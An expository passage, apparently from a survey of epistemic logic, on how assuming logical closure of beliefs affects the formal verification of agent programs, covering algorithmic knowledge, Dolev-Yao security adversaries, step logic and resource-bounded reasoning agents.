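Verification results are meaningless in states where explosion occurs. The requirement "the controller opens the windows only when it believes there is smoke" passes in those states whatever the controller does, because the closed set contains *smoke*. The requirement that the agent never pursues a goal it believes it has achieved fails there as soon as the agent has any goal. The real controller may be working normally with two conflicting entries in its memory, both unrelated to smoke.

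Alechina and Logan mention that the contradiction can be avoided by describing the agent as having beliefs about its sensors, since "sensor 1 reads warm" and "sensor 2 reads cold" are consistent. This description fits a program that reasons about readings, but not one whose rules treat each reading as a fact about the room. The verifier must also leave out any constraint that both sensors are accurate, because it would bring the contradiction back.

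### A safety check that passes wrongly

A small change to the vacuum cleaner shows how closure can hide a dangerous fault. The robot is in room 1 with a charged battery and the goal *clean1*. Someone has spilled water on the floor, and a sensor has added *wet1* to the belief base. The robot also stores the conditional *wet1* → *hazard1*. Its program has two rules:

1. If it has the goal *clean1* and its battery is charged, it looks for *hazard1* in its belief base. If it finds *hazard1*, it sends an alert. Otherwise it sucks.
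2. If its battery is flat, it charges, and it applies its stored conditionals while it is charging.

As before, sucking adds *clean1* and removes *battery*. The safety requirement is that the robot never sucks in room 1 while the floor there is wet. For simplicity, we assume that nobody dries the floor.

| | Closed model | Real program |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the first test for *hazard1* | succeeds | fails |
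| First action | alert | suck |
| Second action | alert | charge, which adds *hazard1* |
| Safety requirement | holds | violated |

In the closed model, the robot believes *hazard1* from the start, so it keeps sending alerts and never sucks anything up. A model checker would report that the requirement holds in every reachable state. The real robot sucks up water with its first action and doesn't work out that the floor is hazardous until it recharges.

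The designer could instead make the robot suck only if it finds *safe1*, and store the conditional *dry1* → *safe1*. A robot that has not applied this conditional never sucks on a wet floor. But on a dry floor it waits forever, because it applies conditionals only while charging and its battery stays full. The closed model would now give the right verdict on safety but the wrong one on liveness, because it predicts that the robot will clean the dry room.

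### Which verdicts can a verifier trust?

Alechina and Logan warn that closure can lead to incorrect ascriptions of belief, but they do not work out which verdicts the mistakes affect. For many requirements, this follows from two assumptions. The first is that the closed model and the real program have identical runs, so they pass through the same states in the same order and differ only in the beliefs that the verifier ascribes in each state. The second is that the closed set contains all the explicit beliefs. If E(s) is the set of explicit beliefs in state s and C(s) is the closed set, then:

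E(s) ⊆ C(s) for every state s

If the real program satisfies the requirement "the agent will come to believe φ", then every run reaches a state s in which φ is in E(s). By the second assumption, φ is also in C(s), so the closed model satisfies the requirement too. Therefore, if the closed model fails the requirement, so does the real program. But the real program may fail even when the closed model passes, because a run may reach a state s with φ in C(s) but never one with φ in E(s).

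By contrast, for the requirement "the agent never believes φ", a pass is always correct but a failure may be a false alarm. If the closed model satisfies the requirement, φ is not in C(s) for any reachable state s, so it cannot be in E(s) either. A failure may be a false alarm because closure can put φ in C(s) even if the program never derives it.

The same argument applies to more complex requirements once they are written using only "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually", with "not" applied only to basic statements such as Bφ. If no Bφ has a "not" in front of it, adding beliefs can only help to satisfy the requirement, so the verifier can trust a failure. If every Bφ has a "not" in front of it, adding beliefs can only help to violate the requirement, so the verifier can trust a pass. For example, Bp → ¬Gp becomes "not Bp, or not Gp", so the verifier can trust a pass.

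| Requirement | Reliable verdict |
|---|---|
| The cash machine pays only when it believes the customer has credit | failure |
| The vacuum cleaner will come to believe that both rooms are clean | failure |
| The robot heads for the charger whenever it believes its battery is low | pass |
| The agent never pursues what it believes it has achieved | pass |
| Whenever the robot believes the lift is out of order, it believes the customer needs a message | neither |

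The last requirement has the form Bp → Br, which is equivalent to ¬Bp ∨ Br, so assuming closure can cause errors in both directions. The closed model wrongly satisfies the requirement if the robot stores p and the conditionals leading to r but has not applied them. It wrongly violates the requirement if the robot has an unapplied conditional leading to p and nothing that leads to r, because the closed set then contains p but not r, while the robot explicitly believes neither.

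The second assumption holds if C(s) is the closure of E(s), but it does not hold for every closed operator. The knowledge operator K, for example, does not satisfy it, because a program can store falsehoods, such as robot r1's outdated belief about burned garbage, but cannot know them.

Assuming closure can also give a wrong verdict when the agent uses the closed-world assumption. Under the AgentSpeak definition, an agent that stores p and p → q, but has not derived q, believes ¬q. The closure of its two stored formulas contains q but not ¬q. A verifier using the closed model could therefore prove that the agent never believes ¬q, although the real program believes ¬q and acts on it.

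### When beliefs change what the program does

The first assumption, that the runs are identical, fails whenever a program acts on a test for a belief that only the closed set contains. Neither guarantee then survives. The robot on the wet floor is a counterexample to both:

- **"The robot never believes *clean1*."** This passes in the closed model, where the robot only sends alerts. It is false of the real program, which adds *clean1* when it sucks.
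- **"The robot will come to believe *clean1*."** This fails in the closed model but is true of the real program.

In both cases, the extra belief *hazard1* prevents the action that would have produced the belief *clean1*, so adding a belief at one moment can leave the agent with fewer beliefs later.

The same effect occurs when a program tests for knowledge and the verifier changes what the program knows at the start. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* discusses a program that keeps adding 1 to a variable y if it knows that x = 0. Suppose y starts at 0 and the program does not know the value of x. Then y never changes, so the safety property "y is never 1" holds. If the verifier restricts the starting states to those with x = 0, the program knows that x = 0 and increments y, so the property fails. If the program instead increments y only when it does not know that x =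 0, the same restriction makes it violate the liveness property "y is eventually 1". With an ordinary program, restricting the starting states only removes runs, so a property that held on every run still holds.

The muddy children puzzle is a less artificial example. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether each child knows she is muddy. Suppose only children 1 and 2 are muddy. Each sees one muddy forehead, so both answer "no" the first time. Child 2 then reasons that if she were clean, child 1 would have seen no mud and answered "yes", so she knows she is muddy. Child 1 reasons the same way.

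If the father had announced that child 1 was muddy, the children would have started with more information. But child 1 would then answer "yes" immediately, whether or not child 2 was muddy, so child 2 would learn nothing from the answer and would never find out which was the case.

The researcher Sanders considered this behaviour counterintuitive, since adding information can invalidate a safety property that the verifier has already proved. The note defends the behaviour on the grounds that "y is never 1" should not still hold once the program learns the fact that is supposed to start it counting. A well-designed program tests for knowledge so that it acts only when acting is safe, and the verifier should prove such a safety property for every set of starting states, not just the largest one.

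A verifier can treat closure similarly, by checking the program for every amount of inference it might have done. Whenever the program tests for a formula that follows from its belief base but is not stored there, the model includes both possible results. For the robot on the wet floor, the model checker would then find the run in which the test for *hazard1* fails and the robot sucks. If a requirement about the robot's actions holds on all runs of this larger model, it also holds for the real program, because the model includes all of the program's runs. This assumes that the program derives only what follows from its current belief base, so it must withdraw a conclusion when it deletes the premises. The larger model has more states to check, and it can raise false alarms about a program that always draws the necessary inference in time.

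### Two conditions for assuming closure

Alechina and Logan give two conditions under which a verifier can safely assume closure for an agent that answers queries or chooses actions on the basis of its beliefs:

1. The beliefs are closed under the agent's own internal logic or query-answering algorithm, so the agent can actually derive everything that the verifier ascribes to it.
2. The model can treat time coarsely, and the agent's algorithm finishes within a reasonably short time.

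The robot on the wet floor can satisfy the first condition and still violate the second, because it can derive *hazard1* but acts before doing so. If the designer changed the program to apply all its conditionals after every change to the belief base and before every test, a verifier could assume closure under those conditionals. The robot that misses its charger violates the first condition because it has no rule that leads from *room2* to *charger_here*.

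Alechina and Logan apply the conditions to forward chaining, a common method of inference. The program looks for a rule whose premises are all in its belief base, adds the conclusion, and repeats this until it can add nothing new. Suppose a delivery robot has two general rules: if a parcel is late, its customer needs a message, and if a customer needs a message, the robot must connect to the network. With three late parcels, the robot adds three formulas about messages and one about the network, then stops. If this takes a few milliseconds and the verifier does not need to know exactly when the robot responds, the verifier can reasonably treat these conclusions as beliefs from the start.

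The resulting set is closed only under a very weak logic. The robot can apply a general rule to a particular parcel and use modus ponens, but it cannot derive tautologies or turn p → q into ¬q → ¬p. Two contradictory beliefs are also harmless unless a rule has both as conditions. Closure under the agent's own rules therefore avoids many of the false ascriptions that classical closure produces.

Forward chaining may never finish if the rules contain arithmetic. For example, the rule "if n is a number on the list, so is n + 1" can always add another number. If the program always applies this rule first, it will never reach its other rules. Alechina and Logan conclude that assuming closure is unsafe here, even if the model treats time coarsely, because the model then ascribes to the agent conclusions that it will never derive.

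Alechina and Logan suggest limiting the algorithm to the time between the moments the model represents. If the verifier samples the agent's state every 10 minutes, the beliefs can be closed under 10 minutes of forward chaining. An agent that starts with 0 on its list and applies the rule once a second would then believe that the numbers up to 600 are on the list, but not 601. This limit depends on the computer's speed and the order in which the program applies its rules, so a verdict for one machine may not hold on a slower one. It also doesn't show what the agent believes after three minutes. Alechina and Logan think the safest option is to assume no closure and model every inference as a separate step.

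### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Algorithmic knowledge builds the first condition into the definition of knowledge. Each agent i has a knowledge algorithm Aᵢ. Given a formula φ and the agent's local state ℓ, the algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "?", where "?" means that it lacks the resources to find the answer. With X for this kind of knowledge:

Xᵢφ is true at a point if and only if Aᵢ(φ, ℓ) = "yes", where ℓ is agent i's local state at that point.

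This definition does not require the answers to be correct. A knowledge algorithm is sound if it returns "yes" only when Kᵢφ is true and "no" only when Kᵢφ is false. If the algorithm is sound, the agent knows in the external sense everything it knows algorithmically, so K and X satisfy the containment assumption used earlier.

*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) uses this definition to describe attackers. A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two parties identify each other or share a secret over a network where others may be listening. In the Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol, Alice and Bob each choose a nonce, a random number used only once. Alice sends hers to Bob, encrypted so that only he can read it. Bob returns both nonces, encrypted so that only Alice can read them, and Alice sends Bob's nonce back to him,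 encrypted. Each party can then be confident of talking to the other only if an eavesdropper cannot learn the nonces.

Let *has*(m) mean that m is part of some message the adversary has intercepted, whether or not the adversary can decrypt it. A natural way to state secrecy is that the adversary never knows *has*(n), where n is Alice's nonce. With the operator K, this requirement fails as soon as the adversary intercepts Bob's reply. At every point where the adversary has that same encrypted message, n is part of it, so K(*has*(n)) is true even though the adversary lacks the key.

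With the knowledge operator K, the verifier therefore flags any protocol that sends an encrypted secret over the network, however strong the encryption. This is a false alarm of the kind derived earlier for "the agent never believes φ". An adversary who only listens has no effect on the exchange, so the runs are the same whichever kind of knowledge the verifier ascribes to the adversary. A proof of secrecy with K would be reliable, but secure protocols would also fail the test.

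Halpern and Pucella state secrecy as ¬X(*has*(n)) instead, meaning that the adversary cannot compute that it has the nonce n. They begin with the field's standard adversary, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This adversary can split a message into its parts and decrypt anything for which it has the key, but it cannot break encryption. Its knowledge algorithm searches the intercepted messages for keys, using each key it finds to look for more, until it finds no new ones. It then uses these keys to search the messages for n, and returns "yes" if it finds n and "?" otherwise. Halpern and Pucella prove that this algorithm finds exactly the messages that the Dolev-Yao rules allow the adversary to extract.

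### Only as strong as the assumed algorithm

Replacing K with X stops the false alarms, but a secrecy proof now applies only to adversaries with the assumed abilities. Halpern and Pucella give an extreme example, the Duck-Duck-Goose protocol, in which an agent sends its secret key over the network one bit at a time. Anyone who knows the protocol can write down the bits and read the key, but the Dolev-Yao adversary has no rule for combining bits into a key, so the protocol passes the secrecy check.

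Adding a rule that builds keys from bits does not solve this problem, because an adversary that had received a 0 and a 1 could then build every possible key and decrypt everything. Halpern and Pucella instead use an algorithm that returns "yes" once the adversary has recorded all the bits of the key. The algorithm captures something the adversary knows about this particular protocol, which is difficult to express as a general rule about messages.

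Gavin Lowe gives a more realistic example. A server sends Alice a random number, and she returns it encrypted with her password. An eavesdropper who intercepts both messages can guess a password, encrypt the number with it and compare the result with Alice's reply. If they match, the guess is right. None of this requires contacting the server, and if the password is a four-digit code, a computer can try all 10,000 possibilities almost instantly. The Dolev-Yao adversary never guesses, so Halpern and Pucella give another knowledge algorithm that also returns "yes" when the intercepted messages are enough to confirm a guess.

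The following table compares the verdicts, assuming that different messages or keys always produce different encrypted messages.

| What the adversary intercepts | Knows the secret according to K | Knows it according to the Dolev-Yao algorithm | Could a real attacker get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonce encrypted with a strong key | yes | no | no |
| The same, together with the decryption key | yes | yes | yes |
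| A key sent one bit at a time | yes | no | yes |
| A number, then the same number encrypted with a password | yes | no | yes, if the password is easy to guess |

K gives the same answer in every row, so it cannot help a designer choose between these protocols. The Dolev-Yao algorithm distinguishes the first two but misses the attacks in the last two. For secrecy, an adversary model that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because it certifies protocols that someone can break.

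Such failures have happened with real protocols. Halpern and Pucella mention several that are secure against a Dolev-Yao adversary but become insecure when combined with certain encryption schemes, including some that use exclusive-or. Researchers had analysed the original Needham-Schroeder protocol assuming that the adversary was an outsider. In 1995, Lowe found that an insider, someone with whom the other participants are willing to start an exchange, could attack the protocol so that it no longer guaranteed who was talking to whom.

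One response is to prove security against a whole class of algorithms. In computational cryptography, an adversary can be any algorithm that uses random choices and runs in polynomial time. Halpern and Pucella represent this by making the knowledge algorithm part of the adversary's local state and including the runs for every algorithm in the class. If the verifier only wants to reason about whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message, and not how, they recommend a simpler model in their earlier comparison of approaches. This model has no algorithm, only worlds in which the eavesdropper has succeeded and worlds in which she has not, with a probability for each group.

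An active adversary can also send messages, so its knowledge affects the runs. In Halpern and Pucella's model, it may send anything it can construct from the messages for which its algorithm returns "yes". More knowledge gives it more messages to choose from, but it never has to send any of them. If one algorithm returns "yes" whenever another does, an adversary using the first has all the runs of an adversary using the second, and possibly more. A proof of secrecy against the stronger adversary therefore still covers the weaker one. The robot on the wet floor is different because its extra belief removes an action it would otherwise have performed.

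### Knowledge derived from rules

A knowledge algorithm can be any algorithm, so the operator X has no interesting logical properties in general. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* studies the case in which the agent reasons with explicit rules. The agent's observations are the facts it can read directly from its local state, and Xφ is true if and only if the rules derive φ from those observations.

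The Dolev-Yao adversary needs only a few rules. It has every message it receives. If it has a combined message, it has both parts, and if it has an encrypted message and the matching decryption key, it has the contents. Suppose it has intercepted a message m encrypted with key k₁, and the key for decrypting m, itself encrypted with k₂. The adversary cannot derive *has*(m) from these rules, so X(*has*(m)) is false, although K(*has*(m)) is true. If it then intercepts the decryption key for k₂, it can decrypt the key for m and then m itself, so X(*has*(m)) becomes true as well.

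With explicit rules, the verifier can read the properties of X directly from the agent's program. A rule that derives q from p₁ and p₂ becomes the axiom (Xp₁ ∧ Xp₂) → Xq. The agent's knowledge is closed under these rules and no others. Pucella also shows that the Dolev-Yao rules belong to a class for which a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a derivation exists. This result matters for Alechina and Logan's second condition because algorithmic knowledge usually treats the algorithm's answer as instantaneous, however long the computation would take, so the verifier must check separately that the agent can finish in time.

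With rules of this kind, an agent never loses a conclusion by making more observations. The rules therefore cannot represent the closed-world assumption, under which an agent stops believing ¬p when it learns p. A verifier needs a more general knowledge algorithm to describe such an agent.

Pucella also warns that notation can bring back some of the closure the verifier wanted to avoid. Logicians often treat p ∨ q as an abbreviation of ¬(¬p ∧ ¬q). An agent that knows one then knows the other, because they are the same formula. Pucella avoids this by giving "or" and "if" their own symbols, so that the verifier can decide which equivalences the agent recognises.

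One of Pucella's examples is a set of rules for fast, incomplete propositional reasoning. Under these rules, the agent with two disagreeing sensors, which believes both *warm* and ¬*warm*, can derive any formula q. One rule derives every formula from a contradiction, but deleting it would not prevent explosion. Another rule derives *warm* ∨ q from *warm*, where *warm* ∨ q abbreviates ¬(¬*warm* ∧ ¬q). A third rule derives q from that formula and ¬*warm*.

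## How can a verifier account for the time and memory that reasoning takes?

Algorithmic knowledge treats every answer as instantaneous, so a verifier who wants to check a deadline needs a model that includes the reasoning steps. The standard way is to treat each inference as a transition of the system, like moving or sending a message. A state then holds the formulas the agent has derived so far, and each inference adds another. The verifier can then express "the robot believes r within two steps" as an ordinary requirement on paths through the model.

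### Beliefs with step numbers

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed an early version of this idea, step logic, which attaches a step number to every belief. Jago, in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, gives the general form of its inference rules:

from t: α₁, …, αₙ infer t + 1: α

A verifier can therefore state that the delivery robot, which needs two inferences to reach r, believes r at step 2 but not at step 1. Konolige's deduction model cannot express this, because it describes only what an agent would derive given unlimited time and memory.

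Step logic began as a set of inference rules, with no account of the models in which its formulas are true. One later proposal for such models represents a belief by the set of worlds where it is true, so the agent again believes every tautology and everything logically equivalent to its beliefs, without taking a step to derive them. John Grant, Sarit Kraus and Perlis avoided this with a different kind of model, but some of their models contain beliefs that the agent could not have derived from its earlier ones, so they had to single out the models without such beliefs.

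Thomas Ågotnes put finite sets of formulas directly into the states, and later worked with Alechina on how such states change. His language has one operator for "the agent believes at least these formulas" and another for "the agent believes at most these formulas". Applying both to the same set specifies exactly what the agent believes. With only the belief operator B, a verifier would have to add ¬Bφ for each of the infinitely many formulas φ outside the set. Ågotnes also added operators for what a group of agents can achieve by cooperating.

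### Inference as an action

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Ho Ngoc Duc objects to the usual ways of avoiding logical omniscience, which give the agent fewer or weaker rules. Duc argues that the resulting agents are imaginary, since nobody always reasons in one fixed, weak pattern. Rules weak enough to be realistic at every moment make the agent logically ignorant.

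Duc's solution is to leave the agent its rules and make applying them an action. The notation is that of dynamic logic, which Alechina and colleagues used for the vacuum cleaner's physical actions. In place of closure under implication, Duc has:

(Kp ∧ K(p → q)) → ⟨MP⟩Kq

If the agent knows p and p → q, it can apply modus ponens (MP) and will then know q. Longer arguments become sequences of actions. An agent that knows p ∧ (p → q) can come to know p ∧ q in three steps:

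1. It splits the conjunction into p and p → q.
2. It applies modus ponens and gets q.
3. It joins p and q.

The third step needs p again, so the agent must not have forgotten it. Duc adds an axiom that the agent keeps what it knows, but the axiom excludes formulas that deny knowledge. For example, "The agent does not know q" is true at the beginning and false after the second step, so the agent could not go on knowing it.

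A verifier can read a deadline directly off such a sequence. But the formal system Duc then develops replaces the named steps with one operator, ⟨F⟩, meaning "after some course of thought", of any number of steps. Duc shows that none of the usual closure principles is provable in this system, while ⟨F⟩Kφ is provable for every propositional tautology φ. Jago objects that this includes tautologies too long for any agent to hold in memory. A more practical drawback for verification is that ⟨F⟩Kr is true whether the agent needs two steps or two billion to reach r.

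*A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) models changes in belief as named steps. An agent can perceive a fact, forget one, join two beliefs, or infer ψ from φ if its background knowledge includes φ → ψ. In the paper's example, two care robots watch a lamp that a patient turns red to ask for help. After seeing the red light, both robots believe that the lamp is red, but they need one inference step to believe that the patient needs help. They need two more before each also believes that the other believes this.

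Without the actions, deciding whether a formula of this logic can be true is NP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for several. With the actions, the problem is still decidable, and Balbiani and colleagues conjecture that it stays in PSPACE. However, the number of actions can be far smaller than the number of inferences a real program would make, because the logic represents explicit beliefs as sets of worlds. If the agent's background knowledge makes two formulas equivalent, believing one amounts to believing the other, and an agent that perceives one tautology immediately believes them all.

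### One rule at a time

Jago models programs that use forward chaining and apply one rule in each cycle. A rule matches if the program believes the rule's conditions but not yet its conclusion. When several rules match, the program may pick any of them, so a state can have several successors.

Jago's example is an online shop with two rules. A customer who has spent more than 1,000 is a premium customer, and a premium customer gets 10% off every product. The program starts with the beliefs *spent* (Jones has spent more than 1,000), *laptop* and *glasses* (the shop sells a laptop and sunglasses). For Jones, the rules come down to three:

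- *spent* ⇒ *premium*
- *premium*, *laptop* ⇒ *laptop_discount*
- *premium*, *glasses* ⇒ *glasses_discount*

The program can run in two ways:

| Cycle | Beliefs if it handles the laptop first | Beliefs if it handles the sunglasses first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *spent, laptop, glasses* | *spent, laptop, glasses* |
| 1 | *spent, laptop, glasses, premium* | *spent, laptop, glasses, premium* |
| 2 | *spent, laptop, glasses, premium, laptop_discount* | *spent, laptop, glasses, premium, glasses_discount* |
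| 3 | *spent, laptop, glasses, premium, laptop_discount, glasses_discount* | *spent, laptop, glasses, premium, laptop_discount, glasses_discount* |

Suppose the shop displays the laptop's price to Jones after two cycles, and the program must believe *laptop_discount* by then. If the verifier closes the program's beliefs under the program's rules, the modelled program has this belief from the start and meets the requirement. The real program meets it only if it takes the laptop first. With a deadline of one cycle, the modelled program still meets the requirement, but no run of the real program is fast enough.

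Jago writes ◇φ for "φ holds after some possible next cycle" and □φ for "φ holds after every possible next cycle". At the start, ◇◇B(*laptop_discount*) is true, □□B(*laptop_discount*) is false, and □□□B(*laptop_discount*) is true, so the program can reach the belief in two cycles but is guaranteed to have it only after three. A larger catalogue widens this gap. With 100 products, two cycles can still be enough, but the belief is guaranteed only after 101.

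Step logic cannot express this difference, because each of its states has exactly one successor. If all matching rules fire together, both discounts appear at step 2.

### Does belief without closure have a logic?

Defenders of possible-worlds models have long complained that a list of formulas merely records what an agent believes. Jago quotes the claim that studying such lists gives "very little intuition about knowledge". He replies with a series of theorems about rule-based agents. He assumes that the program's rules never change and that the program never deletes a belief.

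If two states contain the same beliefs, they satisfy the same formulas, including those about what the agent can or must believe later. This theorem holds because only the agent's beliefs determine which rules match. A model checker can therefore merge such states. The two runs of the shop program end in the same state, so its model needs only five states. In general, if a program's rules have n different conclusions, it can reach at most 2ⁿ sets of beliefs from a given start.

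Jago also proves what he calls belief convergence. If an agent can reach two states from the same starting point in the same number of cycles, it can go on from each to a state with the same beliefs. This is because a matching rule goes on matching until something adds its conclusion, so the agent can still infer on one path whatever it inferred on the other. For a finite program, the order of the rules affects when the agent forms a belief but not whether it does. A verifier who checks only the agent's final beliefs can therefore safely close them under the agent's rules.

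There is a complete set of axioms too. Besides standard modal logic, it includes laws such as these:

- Bα → □Bα. The agent keeps its beliefs.
- ◇(Bα ∧ Bβ) → (Bα ∨ Bβ). The agent gains at most one belief per cycle.
- If the agent can believe α after the next cycle, it either believes α already or believes all the conditions of a rule with the conclusion α.

Since the axioms are complete, a program is certain to reach a belief within k cycles exactly when the corresponding formula is provable. For a fixed program, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete. If the program is part of the input, the problem is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the program and the formula. Jago considers the PSPACE result important in practice, because programs are often far longer than the requirements that developers check.

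So the complaint is wrong about rule-based agents. Their beliefs obey many laws, but these laws describe how beliefs change, not which beliefs must occur together. The laws also depend on the architecture. Convergence, for example, can fail if rules can delete beliefs, a possible extension that Jago mentions. Suppose an agent believes both *warm* and *cold* and has two such rules: if *warm*, delete *cold*, and if *cold*, delete *warm*. Whichever rule fires first removes the other's condition, so the agent keeps only one of the two beliefs, and the two possible outcomes never converge.

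### When memory runs out

Deletion is unavoidable if the agent has less memory than its reasoning needs. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008), in *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, model agents with a fixed number of memory cells, each of which holds one formula. In every step, an agent can do one of four things:

- read one of its premises into memory
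- infer a formula from the contents of its memory
- copy a formula from another agent's memory
- do nothing

If an agent's memory is full, a new formula overwrites an old one. The agents move simultaneously, and each can copy only a limited number of formulas. An agent believes exactly the formulas in its memory, so limits on memory become laws of belief. For example, an agent with two memory cells can't believe three different formulas at once, so (Bα ∧ Bβ) → ¬Bγ holds for any three different formulas α, β and γ. An agent whose beliefs are closed under classical consequence could not satisfy this law.

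The test problem uses four premises: p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q and ¬p ∨ ¬q. They cannot all be true, and the agents' goal is to prove it. Their only inference rule is resolution, which takes one formula containing a literal and another containing its negation, and joins what is left of them. From p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ q it yields q, because q must be true whether p is true or false. From q and ¬q it yields the empty clause, which signals a contradiction. In a classically closed model, an agent with these premises would believe every formula from the start. Here a single agent proceeds as follows:

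| Step | Operation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | nothing |
| 2 | read | p ∨ q |
| 3 | read | p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q |
| 4 | infer q | p ∨ q, q |
| 5 | read | q, p ∨ ¬q |
| 6 | read | q, p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ ¬q |
| 7 | infer ¬q | q, ¬q, ¬p ∨ ¬q |
| 8 | infer the contradiction | empty clause, ¬q, ¬p ∨ ¬q |

It needs a third cell at step 6, where it has to keep q while it works on ¬q.

Alechina and colleagues encoded the agents for Mocha, a model checker for systems built from several modules. To find a proof, they gave Mocha the claim that no agent ever derives the empty clause. If the claim is false, Mocha returns a run that violates it, and that run is the proof. By varying the limits, they found how time, memory and communication trade off:

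| Agents | Premises | Memory cells | Copies allowed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 3 | none | 8 |
| 2 | all four each | 2 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 6 |
| 2 | all four each | 3 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 6 |
| 2 | all four each | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 8 |
| 2 | all four each | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9 |
| 2 | two each | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 7 |
| 2 | two each | 3 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 7 |

Two agents with all the premises save two steps by working in parallel. One derives q while the other derives ¬q, and one then copies the other's result. Giving each agent a third memory cell does not make this faster, but it lets them finish without messages in eight steps, the same number as a single agent. With two cells each and no messages, they cannot complete the proof. In the nine-step case, the agent with one cell only stores q for its partner, which has to free the space and later copies q back.

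When two agents have two premises each, neither can finish the proof alone. One has p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q, from which resolution yields only tautologies such as q ∨ ¬q, and the other's premises also yield only tautologies. Together they can finish in seven steps. Each agent reads its two premises and then copies one of the other's, which lets one agent infer q and the other ¬q. One agent then copies the other's result, so that it holds both q and ¬q. It has made two copies and the other agent one, as in the table.

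More memory can also let a single agent reason in fewer steps. In another example, which uses modus ponens and conjunction, an agent with room for four formulas needs 14 steps, while one with room for three needs 17 because it has to overwrite a conjunction and derive it again later.

Even the largest problem has only three variables and eight premises. A single agent with four cells solves it in 16 steps, while two agents with two cells each take 13 steps and four messages. Three variables allow 64 clauses, any of which might occupy a cell, and ten variables would allow more than a million. A companion study, *Verifying time and communication costs of rule-based reasoners* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2009), used Mocha on agents with "if… then" rules and again found rich trade-offs between time and messages in simple systems.

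### From what agents can do to what they will do

The step counts in the Mocha experiments are minimums. Some run reaches the goal in six steps, but the agents may not take that run. They may never reach the goal, because the model allows every agent to do nothing at every step. The results still help a designer decide how much memory to install or how many messages to allow, because if Mocha finds no proof within those limits, no better program with the same inference rules could find one either. But promising a customer an answer within a second requires a result that holds for all runs.

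For that, the verifier has to add the agent's reasoning strategy, which is how it chooses among possible inferences. If the shop program always handles the laptop first, it is certain to have the laptop discount after two cycles. Rakib built a tool called TVRBA around this idea in *Verifying requirements for resource-bounded agents*. The designer specifies some agents in detail, including the order of their reasoning steps, and describes others only by formulas about their outward behaviour, which keeps the model small. The tool then translates the whole system for the model checker Maude. Rakib, Faruqui and MacCaull used Maude in *Verifying resource requirements for ontology-driven rule-based agents* to check response-time guarantees for agents whose rules draw on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. More recently, Nguyen's *Formal Modelling and Verification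 of Probabilistic Resource Bounded Agents* (2023) dealt with agents whose behaviour involves probabilities.

### Guessing what another agent has inferred

Agents that work together also have to estimate each other's progress in reasoning. Before sending its partner a fact, a robot may want to know whether the partner has already inferred it. An obvious method is to simulate the partner by starting from what it stores and drawing the inferences it would draw. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) showed that an agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by running its own reasoning mechanism in this way, if the mechanism meets certain constraints.

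Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about Other Agents’ Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, pointed out that agents with limited resources can ascribe the wrong beliefs to each other. Suppose Agent 2 permanently stores p and the rules p ⇒ q and p ⇒ r, and has one spare memory cell for a conclusion. It prefers q, so it derives q in its first cycle and keeps it. Agent 1 knows what Agent 2 stores and how much memory it has left, but not which conclusion it prefers. When Agent 1 simulates Agent 2's reasoning, it picks r. From then on, Agent 1 wrongly believes that Agent 2 believes r.

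If Agent 2 had unlimited memory and applied every rule it could, the mistake would correct itself, because belief convergence ensures that a simulation still reaches the right final set when it applies the rules in the wrong order. But with limited memory, one conclusion can permanently keep another out. For agents with bounded computation and memory, ascriptions are therefore not guaranteed to become correct, however long the agents reason.

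The remedy is to ascribe a reasoning strategy, such as an order of preference among formulas, along with the beliefs. If Agent 1 knows that Agent 2 prefers q to r, Agent 1's simulation makes the same choice. Agent 1's ascriptions are then correct in the limit, but they may be wrong for a while because simulating another agent also takes time.

A verifier who knows a program's rules but not how its interpreter chooses among them is in much the same position as Agent 1. Instead of guessing, the verifier can include both choices in the model, just as a model of the robot on the wet floor can include both results of a test.

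### A complexity test for omniscience

All these models avoid omniscience by making inference cost something. Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, turn that thought into a general test for logics of knowledge. They look at claims of the form "F is known" that are valid, meaning true in every model of the logic, and ask how hard it is to back each claim with a proof of F. There are two versions:

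- **The Logical Omniscience Test.** A logic passes if, for every valid claim "F is known", F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the claim.
- **The Strong Logical Omniscience Test.** A logic passes if an algorithm, given any such claim, can find a proof of F in time polynomial in the length of the claim.

Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the standard modal logics of knowledge fail both tests. The claim KF is only one symbol longer than F, however hard F is to prove. To pass the first test, these logics would need a short proof of every tautology, which would imply NP = coNP. Passing the strong test would imply P = NP.

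Justification logics pass the test. They replace KF with t:F, where the term t is a reason for F. If a is a reason for p → q and b is a reason for p, then a·b is a reason for q. If c is a reason for q → r, then c·(a·b) is a reason for r. Each dot marks an application of modus ponens, so a claim that takes many steps to establish is itself long. Artemov and Kuznets prove that several of these logics pass even the strong test when each claim also lists the axioms that its basic reasons stand for, because an algorithm can then rebuild the proof from the claim.

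The test measures whether knowledge claims carry enough evidence to make their proofs easy to recover. It diagnoses the problem with KF well but has little bearing on deadlines, because a polynomial bound may still allow a century of computation and the test does not depend on any particular agent's speed or memory. Passing the test also does not make the evidence easier to find. Artemov and Kuznets note that, given only F, finding a suitable t may be infeasible or even impossible. A program can check c·(a·b) quickly if it is given the term, but otherwise it still has to do the original search.

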